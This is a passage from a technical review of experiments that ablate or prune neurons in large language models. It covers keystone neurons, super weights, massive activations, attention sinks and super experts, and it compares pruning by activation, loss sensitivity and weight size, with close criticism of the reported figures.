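One control removes "high-norm" neurons, those with large weights. Removing the same number of them from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised C4 perplexity from 11.78 to 13.60 and lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.3% to 67.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, perplexity rose from 12.42 to 14.55, while accuracy fell from 75.7% to 45.2% on MMLU and from 74.8% to 10.8% on the competition maths benchmark. Neurons with large weights therefore matter more than random ones for answering questions, but removing them doesn't cause a collapse. The reported figures have a spread (±0.62 for the Llama perplexity), which is odd because ranking neurons by weight norm should pick the same set every time.

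Another control tests whether keystone neurons matter only because they are in important matrices. Removing the same number of random neurons from one kind of matrix at a time, such as the up matrices or the attention key matrices, left Llama's MMLU accuracy between 70.2% and 71.8%.

In a third test, Ji and colleagues replaced each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same matrix in the same layer. The Llama model's perplexity on C4 averaged 3,647, seven times higher than when the keystone neurons were zeroed. They conclude that keystone neurons aren't interchangeable with other neurons in the same matrix. That is probably true, but the swap also adds a wrong signal, which zeroing does not. Only the same swap applied to random neurons would show how much harm the wrong signal does by itself.

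The experiment compares removing the most active neurons with removing random neurons and neurons chosen by weight norm. It doesn't include a control that removes neurons chosen for their low activations.

### Scaling and averaging

In two Qwen2.5 models, Ji and colleagues also multiplied the keystone neurons' outputs by a constant instead of removing the neurons. A combined benchmark score dropped steeply whether they made the outputs larger or smaller. When they scaled random neurons, the score stayed stable over a much wider range of constants. They infer that training has calibrated the keystone outputs precisely.

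They then tested whether the neurons act as constants. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they replaced each keystone activation with its average over a response, or with its value at the first generated token. All benchmark scores were again zero.

This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that keystone neurons have large average activations and vary little from token to token relative to that average. Suppose a neuron's standard deviation is 0.3 times its mean. Replacing its activation with the mean then removes only about 8% as much squared activation as zeroing does, so it should do much less damage. Perhaps the average is a poor substitute for the activation on some tokens. It comes from generated tokens, and if the replacement also applied to the prompt, it would overwrite activations that may be very different. If the average was of absolute values, as in the ranking, it would also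 flip the sign of any negative activation. Or the damage may have been mild, as in Qwen3-8B, and the benchmarks too coarse to show it. Perplexity would help distinguish these explanations, but the replacement tests report only benchmark scores.

Their last argument for the importance of the keystone neurons comes from training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 maths examples while updating only those neurons' weights. Accuracy on the competition maths benchmark rose from 49.6% to 51.2%, whereas updating all weights cut it to 31.4%. But the keystone weights moved by an average of only 0.00000005, about five thousand times less than in full training, so the 8B model may have kept its abilities mainly because it barely changed. This explanation fits the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct less well, because its accuracy on school maths problems rose from 29% to 50% after an equally tiny update.

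### Choosing neurons by their response to noise

Qin and colleagues disabled models by removing even fewer neurons, but they ranked the neurons differently. They added random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and measured how much each neuron's activation changed, averaged over 100 repetitions. They then zeroed the top neuron, the top two and so on until perplexity on a 30-token passage had risen tenfold.

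This ranking depends partly on activation size. If a neuron outputs 1,000 on real text and almost nothing on noise, its activation changes by about 1,000, while an activation that always stays between −1 and 1 can't change by more than 2. But a neuron with a huge activation would score zero if its activation were the same on noise.

Across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the sets were tiny. Three neurons were enough in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, seven in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 45 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Gemma-7B's perplexity on WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 9.98 to $6.25 \times 10^{21}$. This is a loss of about 50 nats per token, compared with about 12 for giving every token the same probability, so the damaged model confidently predicts the wrong tokens. The paper's abstract seems to attribute this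 rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-parameter model, but in the results that model's perplexity reaches about 22,000.

Every benchmark score again fell to zero in the three large models tested. The scoring for one benchmark accepts only a single exact phrase, so a zero on it alone would leave the same doubt as before. But Qin and colleagues also print sample answers, and the damaged Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct responds to "What is the capital of France?" with a row of backslashes.

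The method picked the same neurons for any input longer than about ten tokens, and this held in five languages for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Removing the seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also raises the perplexity of the original Llama-3-70B from 4.35 to 33 million. Dependence on these neurons must therefore arise in pretraining, before a model learns to follow instructions. Ji and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most of their models, because the models' keystone sets largely overlap before and after instruction training.

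It is less clear what these neurons are, because Qin and colleagues identify each one only by a layer and an index. They report that three neurons make up $5.9 \times 10^{-8}$ of all neurons in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which implies about 51 million neurons in a model with half a billion parameters. In their slides, they describe such figures as shares of the parameters, but three out of half a billion would be a tenth of the reported figure.

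Most of the critical neurons are in the down matrices of the first and last layers, where other researchers have found "super weights", single weights that a model can't do without. The critical neurons are probably outputs of these matrices rather than hidden units.

### Hidden units in the same study

In a side experiment that bears more directly on hidden units, Qin and colleagues zeroed the most noise-sensitive outputs of the up and gate matrices. Zeroing either output removes a hidden unit, because SiLU(0) is 0. The random figures below are means ± standard deviations over 100 draws for the up matrix.

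| Model | Intact | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Random 10 | Random 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 18.2 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 43.1 | 18.2 | 20.5 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.9 | 73.6 | 77.6 | 307 | 17.9 | 113 ± 191 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 498 | 13.5 | 24.7 ± 19.0 |

This damage is severe by ordinary standards, though Qin and colleagues call it mild, which it is compared with a perplexity in the millions. Removing the ten top-ranked hidden units from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct raises the loss by 1.4 nats, while removing ten random ones changes almost nothing. Removing the next 90 units in the ranking adds very little damage in any of the three models. A high rank alone therefore doesn't make a neuron important, and most of the early damage seems to come from a handful at the top.

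The random column is also a reason for caution. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so some draws must have done great damage while many did little. With only one random draw of 1,000 neurons, removing the top 1,000 could have looked either unusually damaging or no worse than random removal.

A second table repeats the figures for the top-ranked neurons but labels them as random removals from the gate matrix. The label is probably wrong, because removing ten random neurons through the up matrix has almost no effect, and removing them through the gate matrix should have the same result.

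### Sudden collapse

Perplexity usually stays near normal as Qin and colleagues remove the first few critical neurons, then rises sharply when they remove one more. To see why, they tested removing every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has a perplexity of 17.9 with no neurons removed.

| Neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
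| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

A quadratic estimate like the one derived earlier, with one term for each neuron and one for each pair, can't account for this. Fitted to the results of removing the neurons singly and in pairs, it predicts a perplexity of about 23 with all four removed, which is a loss increase of 0.27 nats. The actual increase is 11.4 nats, more than 40 times the prediction.

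The four neurons look more like backups for one another than the tightly coupled circuit Qin and colleagues describe, in which each neuron depends on the others. If each neuron needed the other three, removing any one would break the circuit, but the model keeps working with any one of the four left in place. Removing the neurons one at a time, and restoring each before removing the next, would therefore make all four seem nearly unimportant.

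Scaling the neurons gives a further clue. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, multiplying the seven critical activations by different factors had these effects:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 1,295 |

Halving the activations does little harm, so their values don't need to be precise, unlike those of the keystone neurons in the Qwen2.5 models. Reversing the signs of the activations also does far less harm than zeroing them. Later layers apparently depend much more on the size of these neurons' output than on its direction. That would make sense if the neurons contribute to the "massive activations" in a few residual stream coordinates.

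Qin and colleagues repeated the removals on smaller models in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic and got nearly identical perplexities. They take this as evidence that the neurons aren't mere outliers in scale. The similar results rule out rounding errors but not outliers, because an activation of 1,000 is as much an outlier in 64-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

### Activation with and without gradients

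Models that describe pictures provide another test. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B, each of which attaches an image-processing network to a language model of about 7 billion parameters. They scored each neuron by

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} |s_i|^{\alpha}\,|a_i|$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on picture $i$, $s_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and $M$ is the number of pictures. With $\alpha = 1$, the score is the average of $|as|$, a first-order measure of loss sensitivity. With $\alpha = 0$, the gradient drops out and only activation size remains.

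They set $\alpha$ to 0 for LLaVA, so its result is evidence about activation alone. Zeroing the five top-ranked outputs of the gate matrices, out of 352,256 in the language model, raised perplexity on descriptions of dogs from 2.2 to 8,820, and the model then produced only end-of-text tokens. Removing the same five neurons had this effect for all ten categories of picture, including trains and pencil boxes. Three of the neurons are in layer 1 and two are in layer 30, with layers numbered 0 to 31. Removing five other neurons at random had a negligible effect.

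Zeroing a gate output removes a hidden unit, so this experiment is the closest of these to a test of removing the most active hidden units. But it ranks neurons by their gate outputs before SiLU and before multiplication by the up output. A strongly negative gate output therefore ranks as large, even though SiLU would reduce it to almost zero.

For InstructBLIP, Lu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and had to remove between 1,200 and 10,600 gate outputs, depending on the category, or 0.3% to 3% of the total. They conclude that InstructBLIP is the more robust model. But they changed both the model and the ranking, so they may simply have removed the wrong neurons because the ranking used the gradient. The backup neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct show how this could happen. When removing one neuron barely changes the loss, its gradient can be tiny, and a score that multiplies by the gradient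 may rank it low. Ranking InstructBLIP's neurons by activation alone would show whether the model or the ranking explains the result.

Lu and colleagues also zeroed outputs of the down matrix, which has 4,096 per layer. Zeroing four was enough to break LLaVA. Like Qin and colleagues, they found that zeroing these outputs damaged the models more easily than zeroing hidden units.

### Conflicting evidence on activation alone

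In all three studies, the researchers kept removing neurons until the model broke, so the small numbers are the fewest removals they found that would break it. For the keystone neurons and for LLaVA, they chose the order of removal by activation size alone, and in both cases removing a tiny set at the top of the ranking caused a collapse that random removal did not.

Qin and colleagues got a different result when they compared activation size with their own method for choosing neurons. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, they zeroed up to 1,000 of the most active neurons. Perplexity rose more than under random removal, but only modestly, and none of the models collapsed. Removing the neurons with the largest gradients raised perplexity even less, and the increase soon levelled off.

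Differences in method could explain the conflict. The keystone ranking compares neurons within each matrix and keeps only those that are highly active on all four prompts, so it excludes neurons that spike only rarely. In a single ranking across the whole model, the top 1,000 could instead be neurons from a few matrices that have large activations but do little harm when removed. A model-wide ranking did find the fragile neurons in at least one model, LLaVA. The fraction of neurons removed also differs. The 1,000 neurons are about one in a million of the reported 1.1 billion, whereas the 90 keystone neurons are about one in 14,000.

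Either way, these experiments cover only the very top of the ranking. One percent of the hidden units in Llama-3.1-8B is about 4,600 neurons, roughly 50 times the size of the keystone set. A collapse after removing the top 90 is therefore weak evidence about how important the next few thousand are.

### The top against the bottom

A search found no experiments that remove equal numbers of neurons from the top and bottom of a single activation ranking in the same transformer language model. Dalvi and colleagues compared the top and bottom of their rankings in LSTMs, but for transformers the comparison has to combine results from separate studies.

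The closest experiment to removing the most active neurons used the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 GELU neurons. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) studied 20 neurons that fire together with one particular neuron, whose activation is high on 11.3% of tokens. Balogh sorted the 20 into three groups by how often they fire on those tokens, then zeroed each group and measured perplexity on about 205,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

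| Group | Neurons | Firing rate on those tokens | Share of output norm | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | 90–100% | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 35–88% | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 14–37% | 4% | −0.3% |

The first and last groups have five neurons each, but the core neurons contribute over 13 times as much to the output norm as the other five. Removing the core neurons did slightly more harm, as expected from activation size, but the difference in perplexity was only half a percent. Removing the ten neurons in the middle group did the most harm, both in total and per neuron.

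Balogh attributes the small effect of removing the core to its neurons firing almost in unison and pushing the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and", which the rest of the residual stream already favours. The average effect also includes both a 2.4% rise in perplexity on tokens where the model seemed unsure of the context and a 0.4% fall where the context was clear.

This falls well short of the full test. The neurons are grouped by firing rate, and the specialists, which fire on up to 37% of the selected tokens, aren't necessarily near the bottom of the layer's activation ranking. The last layer is also an unusual place to look for a collapse, because there are no later layers for the damage to spread through. The fragile neurons in LLaVA are in layers 1 and 30, which both have at least one layer after them.

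## Extreme activations and the first token

Most studies of these collapses trace them to a few neurons in an early layer. In many language models, these neurons write enormous values into the residual stream at the first token of a text, and attention in nearly every later layer depends on those values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. The term refers to coordinates of the residual stream, not outputs of hidden units.

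### Massive activations

In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, a typical residual stream coordinate has a size of about 0.2, while the largest reaches about 2,600. In a short text, at most four of roughly 40,000 values are in the hundreds or thousands. These large values always occupy the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in the second layer, hold nearly steady until layer 30 of 32 and then fade. Llama 2 13B and GPT-2 have them only at the first token, but Llama 2 70B and Mistral-7B also have them at other punctuation and at words such as "and" or "of".

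Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote the massive activations in the layer where they first appear, then ran the rest of the model. Zeroing four of them made Llama 2 7B's perplexity infinite. In Llama 2 13B, zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts also did no harm, leaving perplexity at 5.47 in the smaller model and 4.88 in the larger. The models therefore depend on these values, which carry almost no information about the text and act as a bias term that the model stores at a particular token.

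### From one neuron to a massive activation

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations back to single weights. If a hidden unit's activation and one of the weights it multiplies are both unusually large, their product dominates the corresponding output of the down matrix. To find these weights, they ran a single prompt, looked for a layer with a spike in both the hidden activations and the outputs, and selected the weight connecting the two spikes.

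In Llama-7B, this "super weight" connects neuron 7003 in the third layer to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream. It is one entry of that neuron's write vector.

| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.1% |
| Super weight removed | 1,211 | 764 | 35.1% |
| 7,000 other largest weights removed | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.2% |
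| Super weight removed, massive activation restored | 721 | 476 | 50.1% |

Removing all of the 7,000 other weights does little harm, even though some of them are larger than the super weight. The super weight differs from them because it multiplies a large activation.

Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three super weights. Phi-3-mini has six, three in the write vector of each of two neurons. The super weights write to coordinate 2533 in Llama 2 7B and coordinate 4743 in Llama 2 13B, where Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations. Zeroing one of these neurons deletes its super weights along with the rest of its write vector, so it should do about as much damage as deleting the super weights alone.

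*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a sparse set of "sink neurons" in Llama 2 and other models. Zeroing these neurons sharply reduced the length of the first token's residual stream vector. It had the same effect on tokens in long runs of one repeated word, which attract about as much attention as a first token.

The structure of a gated neuron helps explain such large activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the gate results at these tokens are so large that SiLU leaves them almost unchanged, so the activation is roughly the gate result times the up result. In the neurons responsible, the gate and up rows are also nearly parallel, so the activation grows with the square of the input's alignment with them. Raising both results from 3 to 30, for example, raises the activation from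 about 9 to about 900.

The first token's vector reliably turns towards this direction because the token has no earlier tokens to attend to. Attention can only apply the same linear map to it in every text, and that map turns the vector towards the rows. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Something similar happens to full stops and line breaks, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

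Two other studies examine the same step. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) located the step in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B and found that the normalisation before the feed-forward block adds to the amplification. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single coordinate of the block's input controls the step. Once that coordinate passes a certain level, the block's output is close to a mixture of a few neurons' write vectors.

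The values that later layers add to the affected coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the massive activations persist. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations by adding nearly the same values with the opposite sign.

### Attention sinks

An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the current token and the tokens before it. Even when none of these tokens is useful to the head, the weights must still add up to 1, and the weight usually goes to the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that, in texts of 4,096 tokens, more than half of the last token's attention often goes to the first token in all but the two lowest layers. Tokens that attract attention in this way are called attention sinks.

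Massive activations make a sink easy for attention heads to detect because every attention block normalises its input. In Llama 2 7B, the two extreme coordinates at the first token average about 2,557 and −1,507. Before applying its learned scales, normalisation shrinks the vector to a length of 64. The two extreme coordinates become about 55 and −32, while a coordinate of 0.2 becomes about 0.004, so attention receives almost the same vector whatever the first word is.

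Each attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from every available token, then sums the tokens' value vectors, weighted by how well they match. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that the first token's keys and values are shorter vectors than those of other tokens, but its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries. The head therefore gives the first token most of its weight, but that token adds little to the head's output. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that this small contribution is nearly identical whichever token the query comes from, so it again acts as a constant bias.

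Removing the source neuron leaves the first token with a more ordinary vector. Attention heads that relied on that token then spread their weight over other tokens and mix in information that later layers don't normally receive. This happens in every later layer, so changing one early neuron can do damage throughout the network. When Yu and colleagues gave the intact Llama-7B the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", it predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

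Normalisation may also explain why halving Qin and colleagues' seven critical neurons did so little harm. If all the extreme coordinates shrink by the same factor, normalisation almost undoes the change, but shrinking only one changes the vector's direction. Removing Llama-7B's super weight cuts the model's massive activation by 75%. The same cut to the larger of Llama 2 7B's two extreme values would turn the first token's vector by over 35 degrees, perhaps enough to disrupt its match with the queries.

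The massive activation doesn't account for all of the damage, though. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the massive activation, the model regained about 42% of its lost accuracy. The perplexities in the table above show a much weaker recovery, of only about a tenth of the rise in loss. The 42% may also be too high. Two of the seven accuracy scores look like copying errors, because they match the intact model's to the second decimal while the other five stay far below.

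The recovery may be weak because the super weight acts at every token. If Llama-7B also has a massive activation at the first full stop in the input, as Llama 2 7B does, restoring a single value would leave the other damaged.

### A challenge to super weights

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, argue that removing super weights does not harm every model. They tested ten models, and the results depended entirely on how they chose the weights to remove.

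Zeroing weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in five models caused all five to collapse. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B and from 9.48 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini, and became infinite in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. In the other five models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the two largest weights barely changed perplexity.

Yu and colleagues' work predicts the second result, since they had already found that very large weights are mostly dispensable. The result leaves open whether those five models have super weights elsewhere. Llama 3.1 8B is closely related to Llama 3 8B, which collapsed after losing three weights, so a search based on activation spikes might well find super weights in it too. The challenge therefore shows only that weight size is a bad way to find super weights.

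In the same paper, training only the 100 to 8,192 highest-ranked weights of OLMo-1B lowered its accuracy on a four-option science exam from 60.7% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, though in a single run. Changing the super weights evidently harms the model even when the changes come from training meant to improve it.

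### Super experts

Mixture-of-experts models replace most feed-forward layers with many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, looked for experts whose extreme outputs create massive activations. They removed these "super experts" and, as a separate control, removed the same number of randomly chosen experts.

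| Model | Super experts | All experts | Perplexity: intact | Super experts removed | Random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 6,144 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 1,782 | 6.31 | 10.75 | 6.31 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 256 | 3.84 | 6.23 | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15,677 | 3.33 | 5.18 | 3.35 |

Removing the three super experts from Qwen3 eliminated its massive activations and made its attention sinks collapse. This is the most direct evidence that feed-forward outputs affect attention through massive activations. Some experts in the final layers also produce extreme outputs, but Su and colleagues consider them less important because they don't contribute to massive activations.

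DeepSeek-R1's loss rose by only 0.44 nats, but its score on a set of 500 maths problems fell from 97.6% to 4.0%, and its scores on two competition exams fell to zero. Qwen3-8B showed the same mismatch between loss and test scores after losing its keystone neurons.

An expert contains many neurons, so these results don't show how few of them matter. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) searched several mixture-of-experts models for super weights. Removing one weight from each of the same three Qwen3 experts stopped the model from writing coherent text and reduced attention to the first token.

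All the other models Wesel tested also had candidate super weights, but removing them did no comparable harm. This is better evidence that some models have no super weights than the 2026 challenge provides, because Wesel's search used activation spikes. It isn't conclusive, since activation spikes remained after the removals and the search may have missed their source.

### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

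Other extreme values are unrelated to the first token. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied coordinates of the last layer's output that are among the most extreme 1% of values on at least half of all inputs. These are also residual stream coordinates rather than hidden units. Each of the eight models in the study has between 4 and 38 of them.

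Zeroing 12 such coordinates in Llama 3 8B lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.2% to 41.8%. Zeroing 38 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered it from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Outlier dimensions push the model towards frequent tokens. Llama predicted 8,034 different tokens across the test set, and 12,030 when its outlier dimensions were removed. When only those dimensions were left, it mostly predicted commas, brackets and words such as "in" and "and". Super weights have the opposite effect, since removing them makes common words more likely.

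OPT-13B is an exception, and it shows that dimensions with extreme activations can have little effect on accuracy. Its four outlier dimensions average 29 standard deviations above the mean, more than in any other model in the study, but zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Macocco and colleagues found that these dimensions' contributions to the scores of the tokens they promote add up to almost zero.

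### One token can decide the ranking

Suppose a neuron's activation is 500 on the first token of a 512-token passage and 0.1 on the other 511. Its root mean square activation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{500^2 + 511 \times 0.1^2}{512}} \approx 22.1$$

A second neuron that outputs 5 on every token has a root mean square of 5, so it ranks well below the first neuron. Leaving out the first token reverses the order, because the first neuron's root mean square drops to 0.1.

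| Measure | Neuron with a first-token spike | Steady neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square, 512-token passages | 22.1 | 5 |
| Root mean square, 2,048-token passages | 11.0 | 5 |
| Root mean square without the first token | 0.1 | 5 |
| Mean absolute activation, 512-token passages | 1.08 | 5 |
| Median absolute activation | 0.1 | 5 |

Passage length affects the ranking because every passage has one first token. Cutting the same calibration data into shorter passages adds first tokens, which moves neurons that spike on them up the ranking.

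Other summaries of outliers have the same weakness. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues use two measures of outliers in the residual stream. The first is based on each coordinate's root mean square. The second divides the largest value at each token by the median value at that token, then usually averages these ratios over tokens. If the ratio is 5,000 at the first of 512 tokens and 1 at the rest, the average is about 10.8, even though 511 tokens have no outlier. The median over tokens, which He and colleagues mention as an alternative, is 1.

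### Leaving out the first token

An experimenter can leave out the first token when ranking the neurons, when removing them, or both. If the experimenter leaves it out only when ranking, the neuron that spikes on that token would look almost silent and could end up in the least active group. Zeroing that group at every token would then remove the spike and might break the model, which would make quiet neurons in general look essential.

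If an experimenter switches off a neuron that produces a massive activation everywhere except at the first token, the massive activation still occurs, and any remaining damage comes from what the neuron does at other tokens. Structured pruning can't make this exception because it deletes the neuron at every token. A ranking for pruning should therefore include the first token or protect the neurons that produce massive activations.

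Leaving out the first token isn't always enough, since models such as Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B also have massive activations at other tokens. Leaving out only a special start-of-text token can fail too. Qwen3-4B doesn't use one, and Shi and colleagues found its massive activations at the first ordinary token. It is safer to find the affected tokens by the size of their activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues count a residual stream value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

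Mean ablation also removes the spike, because it replaces the neuron's activation at every token with its average, 1.08. The model could therefore collapse even if the neuron only supplied a constant at the first token. This could explain why averaging the keystone neurons was so harmful. It also weakens the earlier inference from Llama-3.1-8B's most loss-sensitive neurons, because the damage from mean ablation rules out a bias that is the same at every token, but not one confined to the first token. Testing for that would require averaging the first-token activations separately.

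Some researchers think sinks do more than absorb spare attention. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful to the model, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work in which sinks encode global information that shapes the output. In a model where tokens can't attend to later text, the first token can't encode information about the text that follows it, though a sink at a later full stop could encode information about the text before it.

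A collapse also shows only that the trained model depends on its massive activations, which it learned to use. A model with a different design can predict text just as well without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. In the standard design, the largest massive activation was 3,818 and perplexity was 10.1. Changing where the model normalises its vectors cut the largest value to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0 and almost as many attention sinks.

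## Removing the least active neurons permanently

A structured pruning experiment may delete more than 200,000 of a model's least active neurons, whereas ablation experiments broke models by removing between three and about 11,000 of the most active. Cherilyn and Safaai ran the most informative pruning comparison, because they ranked the same model's neurons by activation, loss sensitivity, weight size and random order, and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

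### Half of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

They calculated the scores on 64 passages from WikiText-2 and ranked the neurons of all 32 layers together. Starting with the lowest scores, they deleted half of the neurons (229,376), but no more than 70% of any layer. They did this in one step and didn't retrain the model afterwards, although retraining usually repairs some of the damage. Their activation score ranks neurons in the same order as the root mean square.

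Two of the other scores come from methods for deleting single weights. Wanda scores a weight by multiplying its absolute value by the typical size of its input. SparseGPT scores weights using approximate second derivatives of each layer's error. Cherilyn and Safaai turned both into neuron scores by adding the scores of a neuron's 12,288 weights.

They use the name "supernodes" for the 1% of neurons in each layer with the highest loss sensitivity, 4,576 neurons in total.

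| Half of the neurons removed | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) | Supernodes removed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 6.2 | 0 | 0% | 69% |
| Lowest loss sensitivity | 55.8 | 2.2 | 0% | 29% |
| Least active | 65.5 | 2.4 | 19.6% | 28% |
| Lowest Wanda score | 989 | 5.1 | 24.3% | 21% |
| Lowest SparseGPT score | 5,256 | 6.7 | 34.6% | 22% |
| Smallest weights | 9,790 | 7.4 | 41.7% | 30% |
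| Random | 17,429 | 7.9 | about 50% expected | 16% |

Removing the least active half does far less damage than removing a random half. That supports the hypothesis that less active neurons are safer to remove, but not the stronger claim that they are unnecessary. Without them, perplexity is ten times higher and MMLU accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The small differences between the pruned models' MMLU scores mean little. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests that the test used only 100 questions. With so few questions, a score near 30% would have a standard error of about 4.6 points.

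Deleting whole neurons also harms the model much more than deleting the same share of individual weights. In their original form, Wanda and SparseGPT remove half of the feed-forward weights but can leave part of every neuron in place. Perplexity then rises only to 9.3 with Wanda and 8.9 with SparseGPT.

The neuron version of Wanda may perform poorly because its score depends too little on the neuron's activation. Two thirds of a neuron's weights are in its gate and up rows, where the score depends on the size of the neuron's inputs instead. If those rows dominate the sum, the score mostly measures incoming weight size. Activation enters the score only through the weights in the write vector, where the sum is the neuron's typical activation times the total size of those weights, which is close to the contribution norm.

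### Why random removal does so much damage

Removing a random half of the neurons is a harsh control because it can remove neurons the model can't work without. If there are three such neurons, such as the sources of the model's massive activations, random removal keeps all three only one time in eight. Removing the half with the lowest root mean square activation almost always keeps them, because their spikes are so large.

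The gap between 65.5 and 17,429 could therefore come largely from a few of the most active neurons. The gap doesn't show that a quiet neuron is much less important than a typical one. A fairer control would draw the random neurons from outside the most active 1%, so that neither set included the critical neurons. The result still matters to someone who wants a smaller model, because any usable ranking must not select those neurons for removal.

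### Other models

In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which has a perplexity of 2.79 when intact, activation is a clearly worse guide than loss sensitivity.

| Neurons removed from Llama-3.1-70B | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss sensitivity | 6.23 | 10.71 | 36.29 |
| Lowest Wanda score | 8.96 | 15.43 | 349 |
| Least active | 8.81 | 26.84 | 421 |
| Smallest weights | 30.22 | 123.48 | 14,061 |
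| Lowest SparseGPT score | 73.00 | 224.41 | 24,717 |

With half of the neurons removed, the Wanda ranking also does better than the activation ranking in the 70B model, which it did not do in the 8B model. Removing the least active half degrades the 70B model by about 2.3 nats, almost the same as in the 8B model, while removing the half that Wanda ranks lowest degrades the 8B model by 5.1 nats and the 70B model by 1.7.

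Pruning by activation does even worse on exam questions. The intact 70B model averages 79.2% accuracy over eight tests. Accuracy falls to 54.6% after removing the neurons with the lowest loss sensitivity, 53.0% after pruning with Wanda, 44.6% after pruning by weight size and 43.0% after pruning by activation. The model pruned by activation is less accurate than the one pruned by weight size, although its perplexity is much lower.

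Activation may do worse than loss sensitivity at 30% and 50% partly because a single activation ranking across all layers can remove too many neurons from layers with small activations. Loss sensitivity is comparable across layers because it is an estimated rise in loss. This difference can't explain the result at 70% if the limit of 70% per layer applied to this model too, because every layer then lost exactly 70% of its neurons under every ranking. The rankings would have differed only in which neurons they chose within each layer, yet activation still gave a perplexity over ten times higher than loss sensitivity.

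Wanda's performance varies greatly between models of similar size. When half of the neurons are removed using Wanda, perplexity is 62 in Llama 2 7B, 89 in Qwen2-7B and 352 in Mistral-7B, compared with 20, 21 and 25 using a close variant of the loss-sensitivity ranking. In OLMo-2-7B, whose perplexity is 6.03 before removal, Wanda gives 15.20 and loss sensitivity gives 15.43, so using gradients brings no benefit in that model. Ranking by weight size gives 134 in the same model, and random removal gives well over 1,000.

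### How far activation and loss sensitivity agree

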